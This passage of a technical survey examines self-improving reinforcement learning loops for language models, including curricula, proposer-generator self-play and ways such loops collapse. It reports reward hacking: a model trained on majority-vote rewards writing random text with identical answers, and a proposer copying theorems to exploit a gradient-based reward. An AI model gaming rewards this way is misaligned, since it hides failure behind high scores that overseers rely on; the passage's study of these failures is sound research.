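Chen and Jiang write that this training often led to proof strategies that the general network had missed even after days of search. If so, practice on variants helped the system find strategies that more search alone did not. The Olympiad result alone can't establish this, because several days of training also give the system many more chances to find a proof.

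*LADDER* (2025) used a similar method on integrals from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. For each integral that its trained model still failed to solve, the system generated about 800 variants by modifying the integral and then modifying the resulting variants. It then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on these variants, using numerical integration to check the answers. An integral counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point in the process.

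That standard is generous because it gives the model many attempts, so the result is closer to pass@k at a large k than to pass@1. A fair test of the training would give the starting model the same number of attempts. But for someone who needs the answer to one hard problem, a single verified solution is enough, however many attempts it took.

In both systems, the variants relate to a target that someone else chose. Other loops train a proposer to write its own problems.

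### When the next problem is too far away

In the example at the start of this section, a model with 80% accuracy per step solves 1.2% of 20-step problems but only about two in ten billion 100-step problems. It would need 95.5% accuracy per step to solve even 1% of the 100-step problems. If the collection has only five-step and 100-step problems, the model must reach that accuracy by practicing on the short ones alone, and it makes no visible progress on the long ones in the meantime.

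Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyze this situation mathematically. In their task, a small transformer applies a list of operations one after another and receives a reward only if the final result is correct. It already knows how to carry out each operation but has to learn which one comes next. They prove that reinforcement learning succeeds on short lists, but beyond a critical length, the initial training signal is exponentially small.

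A mixture of lengths can overcome this. Short lists provide a signal first, and what the model learns from them makes slightly longer lists solvable. If each length is only a modest multiple of the previous one, the longer lists provide a signal before the shorter ones stop providing one, and progress is steady. Larger jumps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. The problems don't have to be in order, because the easier ones become learnable first anyway.

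Experiments with multiplication followed the same pattern. The model progressed steadily from shorter to longer numbers when the training set had a smooth range of lengths. With only a few widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time before jumping, and in some cases it never jumped.

Problems closely spaced in difficulty are not enough if the harder ones require a skill that the easier ones don't teach. The proof by Huang, Wen and colleagues rules out this difficulty by assuming that the model has already mastered every operation. Lee and colleagues encountered it with multiplication. When a model gave the product without written steps, it did poorly on longer numbers and the loop could not start. Writing out the partial products turned a long multiplication into many short operations that the model had already practiced.

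*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tested a curriculum that moved a model to harder groups of problems according to its current solve rate. Moving to a moderately harder group could improve performance, but raising the difficulty further did not reliably add to the gain. According to the paper, difficulty measured before training goes out of date as the model improves, so a fixed order can give it problems of the wrong difficulty.

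### Crossing the gap with a teacher

If a model can't solve a problem, it can learn from a worked solution. In the theory by Huang, Wen and colleagues, supervised training on worked steps succeeds at lengths where reinforcement learning from scratch stalls, because the model gets feedback on every step. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* trains the model on a small number of worked solutions, then returns to ordinary RLVR.

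As with R1-Zero, a problem provides no training signal if the model's attempts all fail, or if they all succeed. With solve rate p and G independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

This is highest at p = 50%. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its solve rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate or lower, a group of 16 attempts contains no successes at least 83% of the time.

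Training runs for three rounds, each with three stages:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the number of attempts before the first success determines the difficulty. "Frontier" problems take between 33 and 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems remain unsolved after 256.
2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the model trains on them.
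3. The developers choose a range of difficulty and run standard RLVR on it. They try to include as many hard problems as they can while keeping enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

The curriculum did not always go from easy to hard. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on Beyond problems in the first round and on all difficulties in the third.

The experiments compared the curriculum with plain RLVR and with the untrained base model, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after plain RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum. Plain RLVR sometimes did better than the curriculum. With Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2%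 to 36.7%, while the curriculum raised it to 33.3%.

Across the five models, training reduced the number of test problems unsolved after 256 attempts from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that the base models had not, but no longer solved 38 others. These totals are approximate, because the paper counts 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, while its benchmark scores imply only 53.

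There are other reasons for caution. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and the two AIME tests make up two-thirds of the average. The paper gives two values for the pass@1 of the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%, although both are well above the 24.0% for plain RLVR. Some starting scores are surprisingly low. A DeepSeek reasoning model solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, far less than such models usually do. A tight limit on answer length could explain this. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

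The experiments don't separate the effects of the teacher and the curriculum. Each model saw between 60 and 103 worked solutions in total, and no experiment tested what those solutions would achieve without the reinforcement learning, or how plain RLVR would perform if it began with the same solutions.

The benefit of repeating the rounds is also uncertain. The paper tracks the number of Beyond problems among 1,948 training problems for three of the models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose slightly to 43 and 45. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 61 to 49, 46 and 51. Only Qwen3-8B brought more problems within reach in every round, as its number fell from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

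## Letting the model write its own problems

AlphaProof and LADDER wrote variants of problems that someone else had chosen. A proposer can instead write all the problems the generator trains on and make them harder as the generator improves. Training a proposer requires a reward that favors useful problems. Most developers calculate this reward from the generator's solve rate.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

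Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem if the generator's attempts all succeed or all fail, so the proposer should get no reward for it. Several rules are possible for problems in between. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, one rule sets the reward to 1 − s, or zero if no attempt succeeds. Another sets it to s(1 − s), the variance of the pass-or-fail results.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 1 − s, or 0 if unsolved | s(1 − s) |
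|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule favors the problem solved once, and the second favors the problem solved half the time. The smaller numbers in the last column don't matter by themselves, because training usually compares each reward with others in the same batch.

The first rule might seem to push the proposer toward nearly impossible problems, but those usually go unsolved and earn nothing. If the generator's true solve rate is p, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is

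(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

Under the first rule, the average reward is 0.07 when the true solve rate is 1% and 0.50 when it is 50%, with a peak of 0.65 at about 26%. With 16 attempts, the peak occurs at a solve rate of about 17%, so drawing more attempts favors harder problems. Under the second rule, the average reward is highest at a solve rate of 50% for any number of attempts.

Neither rule depends on a problem's content. Two problems with the same solve rate earn the same reward, even if one teaches a useful technique and the other is just long and confusing.

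### Code execution as the answer key

*Absolute Zero* uses the first rule. Each of its tasks is based on a program, an input and the program's output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives 12. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. In the second kind of task, other inputs, such as the single number 6, are also correct, so the interpreter runs the program on the model's answer to check it. In the third, the model gets half of the examples and a short description, and its program must also work on the other half.

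To create a task of the first or second kind, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter calculates the output, so the answer is correct even if the model could not have worked it out. The interpreter rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and has to write a different one. The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

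Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized in code. Its average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, even though it proposed only coding tasks. Larger models gained more, with the 3B, 7B and 14B versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points averaged over the two subjects. These scores come from one greedy answer per question, so they show that the loop passed the single-attempt ceiling but do not measure coverage.

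The loop came close to training on human-written problems but did not clearly beat it. Starting from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B, *Absolute Zero* reached an overall average of 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 human-written problems. The 7B code model reached 50.4%, 1.8 points above that earlier model, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

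*Absolute Zero* updates the model after every batch, so its progress appears over one continuous training run rather than in separate rounds. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training three times with the 7B code model, using a somewhat different set of benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy by GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour).

| GPU-hours | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
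|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| 20 | 48.9 | 39.3 |
| 40 | 55.0 | 43.7 |
| 60 | 57.4 | 46.9 |
| 71 (end) | 57.6 | 47.9 |

Most of the coding gain came between 20 and 60 GPU-hours, and by the end accuracy had almost stopped rising.

The proposer's reward accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and trained the model only on solving, the overall average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, coding accuracy late in training was 56.9% with the reward and 55.0% without it, while mathematics accuracy was about the same. The version without the reward had only one run, so these differences are uncertain. Even without its reward, the proposer kept changing in both experiments because it shares its parameters with the generator.

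### A vote as the answer key

An interpreter can't answer a word problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They start with two copies of one model, a proposer and a generator, and train them in turn. The generator answers each proposed question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share a of the answers agree with the label, the proposer earns

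1 − 2 · |a − 1/2|

A question's score is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree, and 0 when all ten do. To discourage repetition, the training script groups similarly worded questions and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each question's score. If a fifth of the questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2.

After this training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The script keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The generator then trains on them, with the majority answers as labels. *R-Zero*'s project page gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks after each round.

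| Stage | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| With an untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The first round produced 5.5 points of the 4B model's 6.5-point gain and 4.2 points of the 8B model's 5.5-point gain. Training on questions from an untrained proposer produced about half of the 8B model's total gain. The paper's results table lists slightly different final scores, 49.9% and 53.7%, but the gains are still between 5 and 7.5 points. With more rounds, every model eventually got worse. A 0.6B model peaked after one round, and the 4B model after three.

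On the same 8B model, *Absolute Zero* reached 52.7% on these benchmarks, only a point below *R-Zero*, even though it trained on code rather than mathematics.

When a majority vote decides the correct answer, the proposer earns the most reward if only half of the answers agree, which is also when the majority answer is least reliable. An ambiguous question can earn the full reward if half of the answers follow one reading and half the other. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by executing code, so even a task with a 50% solve rate has an answer that the interpreter has checked.

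The filter removes some bad questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is unclear. Without the filter, the 4B model's average fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. *Survive or Collapse* found that no reward rule it tested kept such loops stable without a data filter. Without the repetition penalty, the 4B model's mathematics average was 45.8%.

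Later methods change where the questions come from or how the proposer is rewarded. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and adds human problems of medium difficulty to the training set. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) compares the majority answers of several variants of the generator and adds a reward when those answers differ. Disagreement may reveal questions that one variant consistently gets wrong, but it can also result from ambiguous questions.

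### Rewarding more than difficulty

Some loops reward the proposer directly for the content of its problems. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes planning problems, such as minimizing a factory's costs under several constraints, and an optimization program finds the exact answer. The proposer's reward is higher if the constraints share variables, so that the generator can't treat them separately, and lower if the proposer just duplicates parts of a problem. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

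Long tasks need another change, because an attempt may get most of the way and still fail. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate phone-style apps and act in simulated rooms. The proposer first carries out a task, which proves that it is possible, and saves checkpoints along the way. A generator that fails the task but reaches two of four checkpoints earns a reward of 0.5. A group of failed attempts still provides a training signal if some get further than others. On AppWorld, a test of using apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on human-written tasks.

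The most direct way to find out whether problems are useful is to train on them and measure the result. Sundaram and colleagues (2026) do this in a method called SOAR, which *CompassPlay* describes and reimplements. SOAR trains a copy of the generator on a group of proposed problems, then tests it on hard reference problems that the base model could not solve. The group's reward is the change in accuracy:

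reward = accuracy after training − accuracy before

If accuracy rises from 2% to 5%, every problem in the group gets a reward of 0.03. A long, confusing problem can't get much reward unless training on it helps. However, useful and useless problems in the same group get the same reward, and every group needs its own training runs. In the reimplementation, each step required 16 short training runs, and the 256 proposed problems received at most four different reward values.

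*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without these runs. The generator's loss on a solution is a number that falls as the model assigns the solution a higher probability. Let g be the gradient of this loss on a proposed task, and h its average gradient on the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

η · ⟨g, h⟩

where ⟨g, h⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. Since a longer g can increase this number without pointing in a better direction, the reward divides it by the lengths of both gradients. The result is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if training on the task moves the parameters in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict.

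The experiment kept the *Absolute Zero* loop and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which neither the proposer nor the generator saw as training tasks. Over three runs, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% in coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics, where results varied considerably between runs. But calculating the gradients increased the compute used from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had 69 GPU-hours, the new reward led by only about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The 32 worked solutions are also outside information that *Absolute Zero* did not have.

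The SOAR reimplementation finished below the untrained model in both subjects. This is weak evidence about the original method, because the reimplementation ran once, for only 20 steps, and departed from the published recipe in five ways.

### Aiming at unsolved theorems

Formal mathematics makes the proposer's job easier because the proposer only has to write a statement, and Lean can check any proof. Dong and Ma's STP (2025) uses this to train a proposer and a generator together. According to Chen and Li's *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), STP's proposer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, then writes a related theorem. The proposer learns to write theorems that the current generator can only just prove, while a set of rules filters out needlessly complicated ones. STP starts from theorems it has already proved, so its new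 statements don't necessarily lead toward those it hasn't yet proved.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, start from the unsolved theorems instead. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play or SGS, adds a third role, a guide that judges whether a proposed problem is relevant and clearly stated. All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. Each round has four steps:

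1. For every target theorem still unsolved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that might help to prove it.
2. The generator makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new theorem against its target.
4. The generator trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

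The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve · R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of proof attempts that succeed, but it is zero for unsolved theorems and for the easiest 30% of the batch. R_guide runs from 0 to 8, with up to 5 points for relevance, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. The reward is the product of the two. Suppose the generator proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so that R_solve is 0.75. If the guide gives 4 points for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for assumptions, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. The reward is zero if the theorem is unprovable or if the guide rates its conclusion as highly complex.

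The guide isn't trained during the loop. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after reading the proposer's output from a long trial run and noting the flaws. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in the wrong format almost half the time. SGS therefore relies on some outside information besides Lean, including human judgments about what makes a good problem.

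The targets came from a large collection of competition and textbook problems that a program had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues used two other provers to filter out easy theorems, and used one of those provers to filter out statements whose negation it could prove. They then drew 5,000 at random and discarded those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, leaving 3,323.

They measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets proved at least once since training began. To estimate where it would level off, they fitted the curve

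R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ the starting solve rate and A the final level. M is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway to A, and B determines how quickly it gets there. SGS had a fitted final level of 67.1%, which was 7% above that of the best of three reinforcement learning methods without a proposer. It passed the reinforcement learning method's fitted limit in fewer than 80 of its roughly 200 rounds. It also overtook STP after about a million attempts.

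### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues then changed parts of SGS to see which ones mattered. Without the guide, the fitted final level fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. The proposer found more theorems of suitable difficulty than it had with the guide, but training on them helped less with the targets. Late in the run, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving such a statement requires establishing only one of the alternatives, so a theorem can look complicated without requiring much new mathematics. The solve rate alone could not distinguish these theorems from useful ones.

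The 1.6-point difference is small. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the final level typically varied by 1.1 points. That data came from a single run, so the test can't show how much a second run would differ. The evidence that the guide improves the problems is much stronger than the evidence that it raises the final solve rate.

When the guide was removed and the proposer's prompt also left out the unsolved targets, the system solved no more targets than reinforcement learning without a proposer. Removing only the guide gave clearly better results, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the proposer which theorems to work toward.

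Another version kept the targets in the prompt but froze the proposer, as AlphaProof does with its variant writer. It beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than both full SGS and the version that removed only the guide. The generator soon learned to prove most of the theorems the frozen proposer could write, leaving fewer and fewer to train on.

The last experiment switched the generator's training to a widely used kind of reinforcement learning. The generator's entropy fell quickly, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on a few ways of writing a proof. Its eight attempts at a theorem then tended to be alike, and either all succeeded or all failed. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it could not learn, and the final solve rate was essentially the same as without a proposer. A proposer therefore depends on variety in the generator's attempts, even when the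 guide and the targets are in place.

### How much SGS gained

Bailey and colleagues report that the trained 7B model solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is about 96 times its size. But the larger model had four attempts at each theorem, whereas the 7B model passed it only after 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per target, counting attempts at the proposer's theorems. Even if compute per attempt grows in proportion to model size, the larger model's four attempts would use only about as much as 380 by the 7B model. The result shows that a small model, given many more attempts, can prove more theorems than a much larger one proves in a few, but not that the small model became the better prover.

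SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 target theorems that the best reinforcement learning method never solved. However, Bailey and colleagues chose these theorems because reinforcement learning had failed on them, so reinforcement learning scores zero by definition. Random variation alone would let a second reinforcement learning run solve some theorems that the first had missed. The reinforcement learning run also stopped after 4 million attempts, while SGS made 8 million. A fairer test would give a new reinforcement learning run the same 8 million attempts at the same theorems.

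The longer run probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. SGS was ahead of reinforcement learning throughout training, and it passed the level at which reinforcement learning would stop improving, according to the fitted curve. It also beat parallel sampling, in which many attempts are drawn from the base model. SGS therefore seems to have exceeded the base model's coverage ceiling on these theorems for the number of attempts it used.

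SGS trained on the same target theorems it was evaluated on. Since the targets came without proofs and Lean checks every proof, the model could not have succeeded by memorizing answers in the training set. But during training the generator made eight direct attempts at every target in every round, and the proposer wrote theorems to help with the unsolved ones. The solve rate therefore measures how well SGS works through a given list of problems, which may be what a mathematician wants. It doesn't measure how well the trained model would do on new theorems.

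Bailey and colleagues also looked for signs that the proposed theorems helped with their targets. As the generator got closer to solving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. We would expect this if the theorems served as stepping stones, but also if the generator was getting better at everything, bringing both the target and the related theorems within reach.

*CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems in a modified version of SGS whose proposer starts from solved targets. The reference gradient came from the generator's own proof of the theorem in the prompt. The proposer learned to copy that theorem because a copy needs almost the same proof and so has almost the same gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, many of them with only the names changed.

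Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original cut near-copies to under 0.5%. After 150 rounds, this version had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the ordinary difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But each method had only one run, and a lead of 21 theorems could easily be due to chance.

### When the number of proved theorems grows exponentially

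Chen and Li ask under what conditions such a loop could keep expanding. They picture all theorems as points in an infinite network, with links between theorems of similar difficulty for the generator. In each round, the proposer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbors. The generator proves the neighbors it can, Lean checks the proofs, and the generator trains on the result. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the generator can prove reliably grows at least exponentially with the number of rounds, under five assumptions:

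1. The loop starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
2. Training on enough proved theorems of some kind gives a generator that, on all but a fraction ε of theorems of that kind, has a solve rate of at least p.
3. The generator's solve rates on two linked theorems never differ by more than p/2.
4. The proposer can find all the neighbors of any theorem.
5. The network is well connected. Every finite group of theorems, however large, has many links to theorems outside it.

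Under the third assumption, a generator that proves a theorem at a rate of at least p also proves every neighbor at a rate of at least p/2, so a moderate number of attempts will find a proof. Under the second assumption, training then raises the solve rate on most of these neighbors to p, and the next round can start from them.

The fifth assumption makes the growth exponential. For a proposer that chooses each neighbor with equal probability, it requires a constant κ such that at least 1/κ of the link ends in any finite group of theorems belong to links that leave the group. An endless chain of theorems fails because a stretch of 1,000 theorems has 2,000 link ends, but only two belong to links that lead outside. An endless tree in which every theorem has three neighbors passes with κ = 3, because more than a third of the link ends in any finite group belong to links that leave it.

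In each round, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

This is above 1 only if the generator's error rate ε is less than 1/(2κ²), a limit that depends on the network's connectivity. In the tree, ε has to be below about 5.6%. If it is 2%, the guaranteed number grows by about 7.7% per round, or roughly ninefold in 30 rounds. The guarantee also becomes less certain with each round, since any round of training may fail. Because the proposer discards neighbors that the generator can't prove, the number of starting theorems needed can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

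The proposer in this proof doesn't learn, but it starts each round from the theorems it reached in the last one, so it keeps moving further from where it began. This need not conflict with the SGS experiment, where a frozen proposer ran out of useful theorems, because that proposer always started from the same list of targets.

The assumptions leave out much of what makes real loops difficult. The third guarantees that the next theorem is never too hard, although gaps between reachable and unreachable problems commonly cause loops to stall. The second requires training to work equally well in every round, even as the theorems get more advanced. Chen and Li show that the loop would keep expanding if these conditions held, but not that the conditions hold for a real model.

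Chen and Li also point out that the generator could prove a growing number of theorems without learning any new ideas, for example by proving ever more complicated arithmetic statements. They propose a second measure, which also counts theorems within a few links of those the generator can prove. A generator whose theorems are spread across several areas scores higher on this measure than one that proves as many theorems in fewer areas. Their improved proposer chooses neighbors that are spread out in this way. They prove that a model could learn the measure of similarity between theorems that this proposer needs, but the exponential growth result applies to the simpler random proposer.

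## How loops stall and collapse

In Chen and Li's theorem, the number of theorems a generator can prove grows with every round, but real loops usually stop improving after a few rounds, and some leave the model worse than it started. They fail in three main ways. The model's answers may converge on wrong ones, the loop may run out of problems the generator can still learn from, or the generator's solutions may become so alike that extra attempts add nothing.

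### Why filtering matters

When a generative model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, mistakes build up and rare kinds of output disappear. Researchers call this "model collapse". Chen, Wang and Qu attribute model collapse to weak verification, along with loops that confirm their own mistakes.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and each round retrains it on ten of its own solutions without filtering them. Suppose also that retraining reproduces the proportions of those solutions exactly. The solve rate stays at 20% on average, but chance moves it up or down from round to round. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten solutions in the first round is correct, in which case the model never produces a correct one again. Eventually the model repeats a single solution, which has only a 20% chance of being correct.

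With an exact verifier, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten solutions is correct. The model trains only on correct solutions, so mistakes can't build up. But the verifier doesn't distinguish between correct solutions, so the rarer ones can still disappear by chance.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the unfiltered case in that the model doesn't learn to imitate everything it writes. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call it an open question how far the earlier findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

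### Agreeing on wrong answers

A majority vote is less reliable than an exact verifier because it selects the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common and the correct answer rarer, which widens its lead in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Its remedy is to give more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool.

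Shafayat and colleagues tested how long a model can keep improving by training on its own majority answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each solution that matched the majority answer. They trained it separately on three collections of problems and measured its single-attempt accuracy on other competition problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, and it peaked at roughly double the base model's. On two of the collections, MATH and past AIME problems, the peak was as high as with true answers.

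The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 mostly harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The same thing happened on MATH when training went through the problems more than twice. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, since identical answers always agree and so earn the full reward.

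As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL distance from the base model both jumped suddenly. Developers can watch for these jumps without an answer key. A gradual rise in agreement is a weaker warning sign, because a model's answers also agree more often when it is improving. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose majority answers on AIME 2025 were almost all wrong from the start. Agreement still rose toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

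Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the problems with true answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. This kept most of the gain on all the test sets, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on each.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the base model once and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.
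- **Using easier problems.** They kept only the third of the problems on which the base model agreed with itself most. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers.

Other rewards that come from the model itself have the same weakness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on agreement and on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Very small datasets were an exception. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on an answer to each one. All its attempts then earned the same reward, so training had no further effect and accuracy stayed high.

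The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Filtering the problems

When the model also writes the problems, developers can filter those as well as the solutions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of such a filter with that of better rewards. They used Qwen3-4B as both proposer and generator. As in *Absolute Zero*, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, the generator predicts the output, and a filter rejects programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice. Without the filter, every readable proposal can enter the training set.

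The experimenters rewarded the generator either for predicting the true output or for giving the same answer across attempts. Under the second reward, an answer that appears in 12 of 16 attempts earns 0.75. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the generator's solve rate, which the experimenters calculated by comparing the generator's answers with either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

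A repeat of the experiment used a tiny invented language that the model had not seen in pretraining. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid program returns exactly one whole number, so outputs can't be ambiguous. The table shows the accuracy after training.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Generator's reward uses | Python (%) | Invented language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
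| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

The model learned the Python task under every combination of rewards when the filter was used, even if neither reward used the true output. Without the filter, accuracy ended near zero in every case, even when both rewards used the true output.

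The unfiltered runs failed for two different reasons. When the generator's reward used the true output, they failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output can change between executions, for example because they print a collection with no fixed order. A reasonable prediction could then count as wrong, so the reward no longer gave the generator a useful signal. This can't happen in the invented language, where the two runs with a true reward stayed close to the starting accuracy.

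When the reward was based on agreement, the generator fell into a self-consistency trap. Making 16 answers alike is easier than making them correct. Once they are all alike, each earns the full reward, and training has no signal to correct a shared mistake. On the Python task, the average reward was close to 1 within about 200 steps, while true accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy also fell in the invented language, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of the trap. Those scores come from 150 test problems and have a margin of error of about 8 points. The drop to 18% is clear, but the gains with the filter are less certain.

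On the Python task without the filter, the generator trained on agreement reached the trap in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues suggest that this better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the generator could settle on a single answer more quickly. No experiment tests this explanation directly, and it is hard to reconcile with their argument that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the invented language, however, the run with the better-informed proposer finished with higher accuracy, 38% compared with 18%.

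Since real filters make mistakes, Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the rejected Python programs leak through. Neither reward in these runs used the true output. Without a leak, the average reward during training was 0.16 higher than true accuracy. With a 5% leak, this gap grew to 0.44, but accuracy on the validation problems only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. Validation accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but dropped to 0.4% with a 40% leak. A growing gap between reward and true accuracy is therefore an early sign of collapse, though developers need some true outputs to measure it. The average over several tests did not reveal the collapse, since it was still slightly above its starting level with a 40% leak.

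In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps before the 5% leak began. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without a leak. Accuracy was much higher when the same leak was present from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning works as long as the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Any leak below 100% should be safe by the equivalent measure for this filter. Pu and colleagues think their loop is more fragile because the bad programs also affect what the proposer writes next.

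### When the labels get worse

A Python interpreter can filter programs, but it can't check whether a word problem makes sense. *R-Zero* instead labels problems by majority vote, and its labels became less accurate as the problems got harder. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked samples of the majority answers against GPT-4o's and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

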